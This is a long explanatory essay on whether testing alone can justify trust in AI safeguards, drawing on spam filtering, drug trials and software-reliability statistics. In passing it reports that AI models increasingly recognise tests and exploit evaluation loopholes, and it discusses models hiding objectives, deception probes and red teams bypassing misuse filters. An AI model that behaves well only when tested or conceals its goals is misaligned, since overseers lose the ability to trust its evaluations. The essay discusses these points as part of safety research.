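# When testing alone is enough: AI safety problems that can be solved without understanding the mechanism

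## What it means to test a safety measure without understanding it

An engineer can come to trust a safety measure by testing it, that is, running it on many cases and counting how often it fails, or by working out how it operates and predicting from that where it will fail. Builders of bridges and aircraft generally do both, while developers of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly test. A modern AI system is a neural network, a program whose billions of numerical settings come from an automatic training process, and nobody can yet fully explain from those numbers why the system behaves as it does. Researchers and regulators disagree about when testing alone is good enough.

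### A filter that works for reasons its author did not foresee

A spam filter is about the simplest safety measure that people trust on its record. The programmer Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, described one that he had built for his own mail. He had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. The word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives (innocent messages wrongly flagged), but the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules threw out more good letters. So he let a program count instead. It took about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 ordinary ones, counted how often each word occurred in each pile, and turned the counts into a probability that a message containing the word is spam. For a new message it picks the fifteen words whose probabilities p lie furthest from one half and combines them:

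P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

If a message were scored on only two words, with spam probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, its combined probability would be 0.9997. Graham's filter treats anything above 0.9 as spam. By his count, it missed fewer than 5 spams in every 1,000 and threw away no real mail.

Little of this trust in the filter came from theory. Graham had not thought of one of its best clues, "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. He set several of the program's numbers by trial and error. The formula is strictly valid only if words occur independently of one another. Graham concedes in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that they don't, but says such formulas work pretty well in practice.

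Graham could print the fifteen words behind any decision his filter made. Gmail's filtering now includes a large language model, and no similar list explains what the model does. The public evidence that it works still consists of counts. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and its *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that users saw 35% fewer scams in their inboxes than a year before. These are the company's own figures, and the second leaves out any scam that users never recognized.

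Several changes in the world would make Graham's count of errors a poor guide even if his filter stayed the same, and he worried about some of them himself. Missed spam is easy to count because all of it reaches the user's inbox. A real letter wrongly thrown out goes to a folder that few people read, and they check it less as the filter improves. Yet Graham rated losing a real letter as roughly ten times worse than delivering a spam, so the more important error is also harder to count. He also wondered whether his mail was especially easy to filter, since it was full of programming terms that spammers seldom use. A second collection of spam gave him a similar rate of misses, but it contained no ordinary mail, so he couldn't use it to measure lost letters. Spammers also change their messages once a filter starts to hurt them.

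Two further changes concern what people require of the filter. The first is using it to screen a hospital's emergency alerts, where one lost message could kill a patient before anyone found the mistake. The second is requiring it to lose no more than one message in ten million. A test on 4,000 ordinary messages is far too small to show that, even if the filter loses none of them.

### Tests, mechanisms and targets

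A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm from an AI system, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or banning abusive accounts. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only the technical measures that developers of the most advanced models use to stop people from getting harmful information or actions out of them.

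A safeguard's failure rate is how often a defined failure occurs, measured per use, attempt, hour or mile. The failure must be defined because one safeguard can fail in ways that have different consequences. A spam filter, for example, can let spam through or block a legitimate message. The failure target is the highest failure rate that is acceptable for a given use. The AI Security Institute advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, and ideally against whom, before they gather any evidence. This order is sensible because testing alone can't determine what failure rate is acceptable. Five failures in a thousand uses is an excellent result for a spam filter but would be unacceptable for a car's brakes.

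Behavioural testing, often called black-box testing, means judging a system only by its outputs on chosen or sampled inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define this formally in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks. A model is a function f from a set X of possible inputs to a set of outputs, and the tester sees f(x) only for inputs x in a finite test set D within X. Any claim about the rest of X is an inference. A lookup table that held a good answer for every input in D and nothing else would pass the test perfectly but be useless on any other input. Real models are not lookup tables, but Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers on a test and compute them in very different ways, one by a method that generalises and the other by a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs.

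Mechanistic understanding means knowing the internal process that produces a behaviour well enough to predict that behaviour in conditions nobody has tested. A plausible explanation of what some part of a network does doesn't meet this standard until it yields predictions that prove correct.

### Outputs, internal signals and explanations

Evidence about a safeguard may consist of outputs alone. Such evidence is easy to collect, and it concerns the actual system, whereas a document about how the developer built the system might not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats the ability to query a system as the minimum any auditor needs, and calls the results of such audits guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That seems right for the questions the auditor asked, provided the system answers an auditor as it would answer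 anyone else, but it is too strong for other questions.

Evidence may also come from signals inside the model that people use because they predict well. The usual method is to train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites probes that caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. Building a probe takes no theory of how a model deceives. Researchers label responses as honest or deceptive, fit the classifier to some of them, and count its hits and misses on the rest. This is Graham's procedure with activations in place of words, and his worries still apply, since the labelled examples may be unusually easy and somebody may find a way to evade the probe. A high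 score shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes deceptive responses from honest ones. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses that information.

To explain the mechanism, researchers also have to intervene, for instance by switching off or replacing one component, and check that the behaviour changes as their account predicts. Complete explanations are rare, and later research sometimes finds gaps even in careful ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a well-defined piece of abstract algebra. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the algorithm these networks learn. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed gaps in both and proposed a broader one.

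Everyone in that sequence had access to the networks, so it helps to distinguish access from understanding. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access an auditor may have. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access opens everything, including the weights (the trained settings) and the freedom to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have any of these without an explanation of the model's behaviour. For example, having the weights makes an automatic search for inputs that cause failures far more efficient. The auditor can then count the failures, which makes for a much better behavioural test, without knowing why those inputs work. The paper makes a strong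 case that outputs-only audits miss things, but much of that case is for better testing. How much explanation adds is still disputed and needs separate evidence.

### When testing should be enough

The claim under examination is that behavioural testing suffices, with no account of the mechanism, when the failure target is within reach of sampling and four conditions hold. A target is within reach when a feasible number of trials could reveal that the safeguard misses it. A team that can afford ten thousand trials can check a target of one failure in a thousand; it has no hope of checking one in a billion. The conditions are these:

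1. Failures can be seen, so that somebody notices and counts them, or at least a known share of them. This breaks down when a coding assistant leaves a security hole that no reviewer spots.
2. Harm is small and correctable in time, so that no handful of failures does serious damage before a repair arrives. This breaks down when an AI system with access to a company's files deletes the only copy of its records.
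3. Inputs in use resemble those tested. This breaks down when Graham hands his filter to an advertising agency, whose ordinary mail is full of sales pitches.
4. Nothing is optimised against the test, whether by an attacker, by a developer chasing a score or by the training of the system itself. This breaks down when a model recognises a test and behaves well only there.

That last example is no longer hypothetical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

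Meeting some of these conditions can partly make up for failing others. Graham's design had a separate delete button for spam, and the filter learned from every message deleted that way. When spammers misspelt a word to dodge the filter, the misspelling soon became stronger evidence of spam than the original word. Visible failures and quick repair thus partly made up for changing inputs and opponents, though the repair was possible only because users could see the failures.

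Seth and Sankarapu sort the problem by the kind of claim a test has to support. They judge behavioural evidence sufficient to show that a model has some capability and to bound its bias or robustness, but insufficient to show that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. This is a judgement in a position paper, not a measurement, but the reasoning is good. One success proves that a capability exists. A model that hides an objective during the test, however, leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This breaches the first and fourth conditions, because the failure is invisible and the behaviour may be fitted to the test. Barez and colleagues also want mechanistic evidence for hidden intentions and for guarantees that reach beyond the tested inputs. They allow, though, that partial understanding together with robust behavioural safeguards may already be acceptable for general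 AI services, with exceptions for high-stakes uses.

### Three candidates, one of them awkward

Low-stakes, reversible deployments look like the easiest cases for testing alone. An assistant that drafts letters for a person to read before sending will make mistakes, but the person will catch many of them and fix them easily.

Reliability targets without an attacker are harder because the stakes can be high, but the test is at least fair. A driverless car's operator can measure its crash rate per mile. Ice and heavy traffic are dangerous, but they don't change in response to weaknesses in the car's software.

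The remaining class is misuse filters with measured red-team results. These filters block requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. A red team, made up of people or programs, tries to make a filter fail in order to measure its weaknesses. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case for such safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

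Misuse filters appear to violate the fourth condition, because people do optimise against them. These attackers also succeed. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, the institute found in its first trends report that safeguards were improving but that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way. If the failure target were "nobody ever gets through", red-teaming would already have shown that all these filters fail to meet it.

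Graham's spam example suggests why this class may still deserve consideration. He insisted that anyone proposing a filter say how well it would work against spammers who knew exactly how it worked, which in effect makes the optimisation part of the test. The filter also didn't have to stop every message. Spam drew at best 15 responses per million messages and was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing, so a filter that reduced the response rate enough would drive senders out of business. A red team that records the hours and money it spent on a break-in is measuring something similar, and a safety measure that can be broken may still be useful if breaking it takes enough time and money.

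The comparison fails in one respect, because a spammer needs millions of deliveries to make a living, whereas someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one good answer. A red team's attack this spring may also have taken much more effort than an attacker will need in the autumn, after someone has published a better method. The AI Security Institute therefore asks developers to keep reassessing their safeguards after release, as new attacks appear.

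## What medicine shows about treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often prescribe treatments that work for reasons nobody knows, so medicine is the usual precedent for trusting an AI safeguard on test results alone. Regulators approve a drug if trials show that it does more good than harm, and they don't insist on a full account of how it works. The argument is that a standard good enough for drugs should also be good enough for a filter or a chatbot. The strength of this argument depends on what makes medical trials informative and whether the same conditions hold for AI systems.

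### Lithium and ether

Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, in which people swing between mania and depression. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) describes its discovery as largely a string of errors. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade gave it to about a dozen manic patients because of a false theory about uric acid. Meanwhile, cardiologists recommended lithium chloride to heart patients as a substitute for table salt, and many of these patients died of lithium poisoning. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou then found, first in dogs, that lithium was safe if doctors kept its level in the blood within a certain range, and a new instrument let them measure that level. He published a controlled trial in 1970, but critics attacked its method, which delayed the drug's use in Britain and America.

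Researchers still disagree about how lithium works. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) reports that many studies converge on two effects: lithium blocks an enzyme called GSK-3β, and it interferes with a cell signalling system that depends on the molecule inositol. Belmaker doubts both explanations because lithium blocks the enzyme only at or above the top of the safe range, and because ebselen, another compound that lowers inositol in the brain, failed to reproduce lithium's effects in important behavioural experiments. Trials and blood tests were enough for prescribing lithium, but Belmaker points out that without a known mechanism, no laboratory test can predict which patients will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version.

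Trials played an even smaller part in the adoption of general anaesthesia. William Morton demonstrated ether in public in 1846, and surgeons adopted it because they could see it work. Fifteen years later, Jackson's *Anæsthetics* still listed rival theories: that the patient was drunk, that the nerves collapsed after overexcitement, that ether caused partial suffocation. Around 1900 the leading theory concerned fats in the brain, and researchers later turned to proteins on nerve cells. MIT News reported in 2024 that the common anaesthetic propofol acts on receptors that quieten neurons. Other anaesthetics act on different receptors, and scientists do not fully understand how they all produce unconsciousness.

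Surgeons could use ether without a trial because its effect is large, quick and obvious, and because somebody watches the patient throughout and can reduce the dose. This reasoning applies to the operation itself but not to harm that might appear years later. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* describes conflicting studies on whether anaesthetics damage or protect the nervous system.

### A plausible mechanism that misled doctors

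Heart attack survivors whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats, so doctors in the 1980s seemed to have good reason to think that giving them to survivors would save lives. Researchers set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test this.

Researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and recorded their heartbeats. Only patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. They kept testing a third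 drug, moricizine, but stopped that too after excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

CAST is strong evidence that a plausible mechanism can't replace a trial. The theory about extra beats also doesn't meet the earlier definition of mechanistic understanding, since its main prediction proved false. But CAST should also worry people who rely on tests, because every patient in the main comparison had already passed a test showing that a drug suppressed the extra beats. The test result was correct, but suppressing the beats didn't keep patients alive. An AI developer runs the same risk by measuring how often a model refuses dangerous-looking requests instead of whether anyone gets dangerous help.

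### Why randomisation can settle an effect without explaining it

If the researchers had only compared patients whose doctors prescribed the drugs with patients whose doctors did not, the extra deaths would have been hard to interpret, because doctors might have given the drugs to their sickest patients. Severity of illness would then have been a confounder, a factor related both to who gets the treatment and to who dies. Statisticians can adjust for confounders they have measured. Random assignment also deals with unmeasured ones, because a coin toss is unrelated to a patient's age, diet or undiagnosed disease.

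In symbols, let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) the same patient's outcome without it, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. Nobody can observe both for one patient. But if T is the treatment that chance assigned (1 for the drug, 0 for placebo), then T is independent of Y(1) and Y(0), and so

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]

where E stands for an average. The left side is the average effect of the drug. The right side is the difference between two death rates, which researchers can estimate by counting. In CAST it was a little under five percentage points. Chance alone can produce a difference, but if the drugs had made none, the 78 deaths would have split as unevenly as 56 to 22 less than once in a thousand trials. Nothing in this calculation depends on how the heart works.

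A clinical trial result is a treatment's average effect on one outcome over the period in which the researchers followed the patients. If a drug saved as many patients as it killed during that period, the trial would show no effect on deaths.

### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that statistics of this kind provide only half of the support a causal claim needs. Under the Russo-Williamson thesis, medical researchers normally have to establish both that the cause and effect are correlated, even after allowing for confounders, and that a mechanism linking them can account for the correlation.

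Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, supports the thesis with cases in which a correlation didn't persuade experts. Two large studies found more of certain cancers among the heaviest users of mobile phones, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judged the evidence for a mechanism weak and thought chance or bias a more likely explanation. His most extreme case is a tongue-in-cheek randomised trial in which people prayed in 2000 for patients who had been in hospital during the 1990s, and those patients turned out to have had shorter stays. Hardly anyone concludes that the prayers worked, because nothing in current science allows an effect to travel backwards in time.

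Jeremy Howick cites aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation as counterexamples to the thesis, because doctors accepted them without knowing the mechanism. Williamson doubts that comparative studies alone established all three, but his main reply is that the thesis only requires a mechanism to exist, and nobody has to know its details. Enough large, careful and consistent trials can show that one exists by ruling out other explanations, although he thinks trials very rarely meet this standard in practice. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, also finds the thesis ambiguous, and defends two weaker versions while rejecting the stronger ones.

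On Williamson's reading, people who test AI can easily satisfy the thesis. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, changes nothing else, and sees refusals go up, the altered weights are the link between the training and the refusals. Nobody doubts that this link exists, but it is harder to tell whether it will hold for requests unlike the tested ones.

### From the trial's patients to everyone else

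Medicine has the same difficulty, because a trial's result applies primarily to the population that the researchers sampled. Williamson describes typical subjects as hospital patients in one region who are not too young, too old, too ill or pregnant. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Daniel Steel both hold that applying the result to other people requires more than the trial's own statistics. Steel points out that the obvious method is circular. To use the result for new patients, a doctor must know that they resemble the trial's patients in every respect that matters to the effect. But it is hard to see how the doctor could know that without already knowing how the treatment affects the new patients, in which case the trial is unnecessary.

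Steel's solution is to learn the mechanism in the group that researchers can study, then compare the two groups only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. For example, the chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats. IARC did not extend the finding to humans because the process involves a protein that only male rats have, a difference that testing more male rats would never have revealed.

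Partial knowledge of a mechanism can mislead here too. In 2000 IARC lowered its cancer rating for DEHP, a chemical used in plastics, because the way it caused tumours in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to humans. It raised the rating again in 2011, after researchers found further pathways, some of which operate in humans. Extrapolation also doesn't always need a detailed mechanism. Williamson accepts Francesco Guala's point that large parts of a mechanism can remain unknown if there are good reasons to think they are the same in both settings.

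The 1989 CAST report said it was unknown whether the result applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors nevertheless extended the warning to forms of heart disease that the trial had never sampled. There is evidence that flecainide is safer in other patients, but some of it is weak. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* cites a study that found no significant difference in survival over six years between 236 flecainide patients with a different rhythm disorder and 154 patients from a research clinic. A comparison this small, without random assignment, could easily miss a moderate increase in deaths.

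### The case for medical AI that nobody can explain

Some bioethicists use this history to defend opaque medical AI systems, such as neural networks that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina. They argue that medical theories are often less reliable than the test results they are supposed to explain. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. For a long time, surgeons removed as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Experienced doctors also make judgements they can't fully explain. If an opaque system is more accurate than the alternatives, choosing a simpler one because it can be explained means more patients get a wrong diagnosis.

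These bioethicists want developers to check each system on data from varied real settings and to compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health. They say hospitals should then use it only for the task on which it has proved accurate.

A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why the last condition matters. It correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed less care could have killed them. Defenders of opaque systems reply that the network was sound for predicting deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would lie in using it to decide who gets that care. That seems right, but somebody has to notice that these uses differ. Checking the network's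 accuracy on the hospital's own records would not have revealed the problem, whereas a doctor who could see that it linked asthma to lower risk would have been suspicious at once.

Other philosophers object that a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always benefit patients more. Patients gain from a diagnosis only if doctors interpret it properly and patients act on it, so a less accurate system that people understand might leave patients healthier. This worry is reasonable, and a trial could test it by giving some doctors the opaque system and others the interpretable one, then comparing their patients' health.

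### How far the precedent extends to AI

People who test AI have a large advantage over doctors because they can give the same model the same request with and without a safeguard, and so observe both Y(1) and Y(0). They can do this a million times without injuring anyone. They still need random assignment to learn how a system affects the people who use it.

Human bodies change slowly, so CAST's 1989 result is still informative. A model with fixed weights is even more stable, but developers often replace models within months, and a retrained model is more like a new drug than a new batch of the old one. The requests people send to models also change.

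Drugs also don't respond to being tested. A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but some AI models can tell a test from real use, and attackers look for weaknesses in any safeguard that blocks them. The closest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance. Because bacteria evolve, doctors can't assume that an antibiotic that cured an infection in an old trial will still cure it.

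Doctors can usually stop a treatment, though not always in time to save the patient. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for every user at once, which is faster than a drug recall, but it can't switch off copies of the weights that the public has downloaded. Identical copies of a model also share the same faults, so an input that makes one copy fail can make the others fail in the same way.

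Finally, drug regulators and companies keep looking for harm after approval. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows why they need to. American regulators approved it in 1999 based on trials that were mostly too short and too small to settle its effect on the heart. A larger trial published in 2000 found about four times as many heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib as among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The manufacturer, Merck, suggested that naproxen protected the heart, while other researchers suspected that rofecoxib promoted clotting. Both mechanisms were plausible, and the trial couldn't show which explanation was right because it had no placebo group. Millions of people had used rofecoxib by 2004, when Merck withdrew it after a placebo-controlled trial in about 2,600 people found nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those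 taking it.

Individual reports from doctors are a poor way to discover this kind of harm, because heart attacks are common anyway and a doctor can't tell from a single case whether the drug caused it. AI developers can record how people use their systems, so they may have better data on use than drug companies do. But if a medical chatbot made slightly more patients delay treatment, the harm would look like ordinary bad luck. To find it, somebody would have to compare the chatbot's users with similar people who didn't have it.

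## How much testing a given failure rate needs

Most of rofecoxib's early trials were too small to determine its effect on the heart, and a test of an AI safeguard can likewise be too small to determine how often the safeguard fails. The number of trials needed depends on the target failure rate, and a tester can calculate it in advance. Some targets that engineers have set would require more testing than anyone could do.

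### What a clean test shows

Suppose that a safeguard fails with the same probability p at every use, and that one use has no bearing on the next. Its chance of working n times in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run would be a surprise, so a clean run is evidence that p is low. Statisticians conventionally treat a result as surprising if its probability is below 5%. The highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open is therefore the p that solves

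(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. If Graham's spam filter lost none of his 4,000 ordinary messages, the limit would be 3/4,000, or about one lost message in 1,300. To show that the filter loses no more than one in ten million, he would need to test it on about 30 million ordinary messages without losing any.

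A target of 1 failure in 1,000 uses requires 2,995 tests without a failure, and a target of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. Engineers state some targets per hour of operation instead. For 1 failure in a billion hours, the formula requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years with one unit or 342 years with a thousand units running at the same time.

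The 95% refers to the reliability of the test, not of the safeguard. A safeguard with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still pass the 2,995-trial test about one time in twenty. To reduce that to one time in a hundred, a tester must replace the 3 in the formula with 4.6.

Good safeguards can also fail the test. One that fails once in 10,000 uses has a tenth of the target failure rate, yet it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the target.

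If the failure rate is p, the probability of at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. When one failure appears, setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 4.74/n. After one failure in 2,995 trials, the tester can claim only that the rate is below 1.6 in 1,000. Meeting the original target of 1 in 1,000 now takes 4,742 trials in total with no second failure, or about 6,300 if a second failure occurs.

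Testers should decide the test's length beforehand. If they extend it to 4,742 trials only because a failure occurred, a safeguard whose failure rate is exactly at the target gets a second attempt, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions raise it more.

### Why the number of uses matters

Popular AI systems get so much use that even very low failure rates produce many failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in a million means 1,000 failures a day. The 3 million clean tests that would support this rate equal about four minutes of use.

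A test can also miss a rare failure completely. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred.

The amount of testing depends on how many failures the developer can tolerate. If people will use the system N times and k failures are acceptable, the target failure rate is k/N, and checking it takes about 3N/k tests without a failure. A developer that can tolerate 1,000 failures a day needs to test only 0.3% of a day's traffic. One that can accept only one failure over the system's whole life needs three times as many tests as the system will ever have uses. The condition that harm should be small and correctable matters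 because it allows k to be large.

A developer can't calculate how much testing it needs until it has defined the harm it is trying to prevent. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" when it argued that one of its models could not cause it. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.

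### The aircraft engineers' problem

Software engineers faced these numbers long before chatbots existed. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours from critical aircraft systems. This was reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose systems failed at exactly that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argues that no practical amount of testing could show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the average wait for a failure would be about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it would be 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow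 more than ten copies.

Programmers usually fix each bug they find, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether a trend of improvement could replace direct testing. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

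Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers tend to find the bugs that cause failures most often first. In a military-style command and control system discussed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

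Their main argument concerns what an observer should believe after a clean test. Suppose that software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it. On one reasonable way of representing this ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and to have an even chance of a billion more, the software must already have run for a billion hours without failure. Prior knowledge helps only if it is very strong. In one example, an observer concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

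Littlewood and Strigini claimed that nobody could know a product was this reliable until it had been in use for a very long time. They did not claim that such products are impossible to build, and American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes out of service per year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. The standards bodies accept part of their argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

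Both 1993 papers also reject the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. If they did, running together two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would give a failure rate of one in a million. Experiments found that such programs tend to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. The same caution applies to using two misuse filters in a row, since a request worded cleverly enough to pass one is more likely than average to pass the other.

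In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit in the 1993 argument depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. Readers often took the limit to be fixed, for example at one failure in 10,000 demands, but the two write that faster computers had already changed it. They add that once simulated tests are easy to run in large numbers, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers can be trusted.

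AI developers can accumulate tests quickly by sending requests to many copies of a chatbot at once, whereas an aircraft control system has to run for an hour to accumulate an hour of experience. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. That is hard to dispute at 1 in a billion, but it seems too pessimistic at 1 in 100,000, where about 300,000 tests without a failure would be enough. A large developer could run that many if a program can grade the answers.

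### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may know how earlier versions performed, or have a mathematical proof about part of the program. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but the usual method requires a prior, which states how probable every possible failure rate was before the test. Few people can honestly give one, and an optimistic guess can affect the result more than the test data do.

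Conservative Bayesian inference needs less from the assessor, who states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "there is a 50% chance that this software has no faults at all". The assessor then calculates the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst case for a broad class of such problems.

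A simple version shows how it works. Let q be the assessor's probability that the software is free of faults, and let x be its failure rate if it is not. After k clean tests, the chance that the next m uses will also be clean is

[q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − x)ᵏ]

The assessor has not specified x, so the method uses the x that makes this chance smallest. With q at 50% and 1,000 clean tests, the worst x for the next 1,000 uses is about 1 in 1,100. Software that bad could easily pass the test and then fail in use. Even so, the chance of 1,000 more clean uses is at least 83%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer.

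For the next billion uses, however, the guaranteed chance is barely above the 50% the assessor started with. The 1,000 tests add almost nothing because a flaw could be rare enough to escape them and still appear many times in a billion uses. If the software fails even one test, the guaranteed chance drops to zero, because the failure proves that the software has a fault and the assessor never said how unreliable faulty software might be. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable even if it has a fault.

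More cautious assumptions can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will be free of failures. Under a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, this takes 4,602 failure-free tests. When the assessor states only part of that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, it takes 46,861 in one of their examples. One failure raises the totals to 9,229 and 52,320, assuming that fixing the fault left the software no more reliable than before. This assumption is defensible because a repair can introduce a new fault, and earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showed that discarding the old record after a fix is less cautious than keeping it.

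For AI safeguards, it is hard to justify the prior beliefs used in the calculation. Nobody can reasonably give a misuse filter a 50% chance of being perfect when the AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it has tested. A record of good earlier versions is better evidence, but still limited. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced an adequate system n times out of n. Starting from ignorance, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 11/12 after ten successes. Mechanistic understanding, where it exists, could justify a stronger prior, which is one way it could reduce the testing needed.

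### Forecasting failures rarer than the sample

Jones and colleagues, many of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to learn about rare failures from near misses. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. By measuring it for every request in a test, they can see how close the model came to failing, even if it never gave a harmful answer.

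The forecast uses only the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and count what share S of the requests scored at least that high. They then fit a straight line,

log S = aψ + b

and extend it to requests too rare to appear in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in a thousand has 1 in 10,000. The line then predicts about 1 in 460 for the worst request in 10,000, and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would almost certainly have been clean.

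Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

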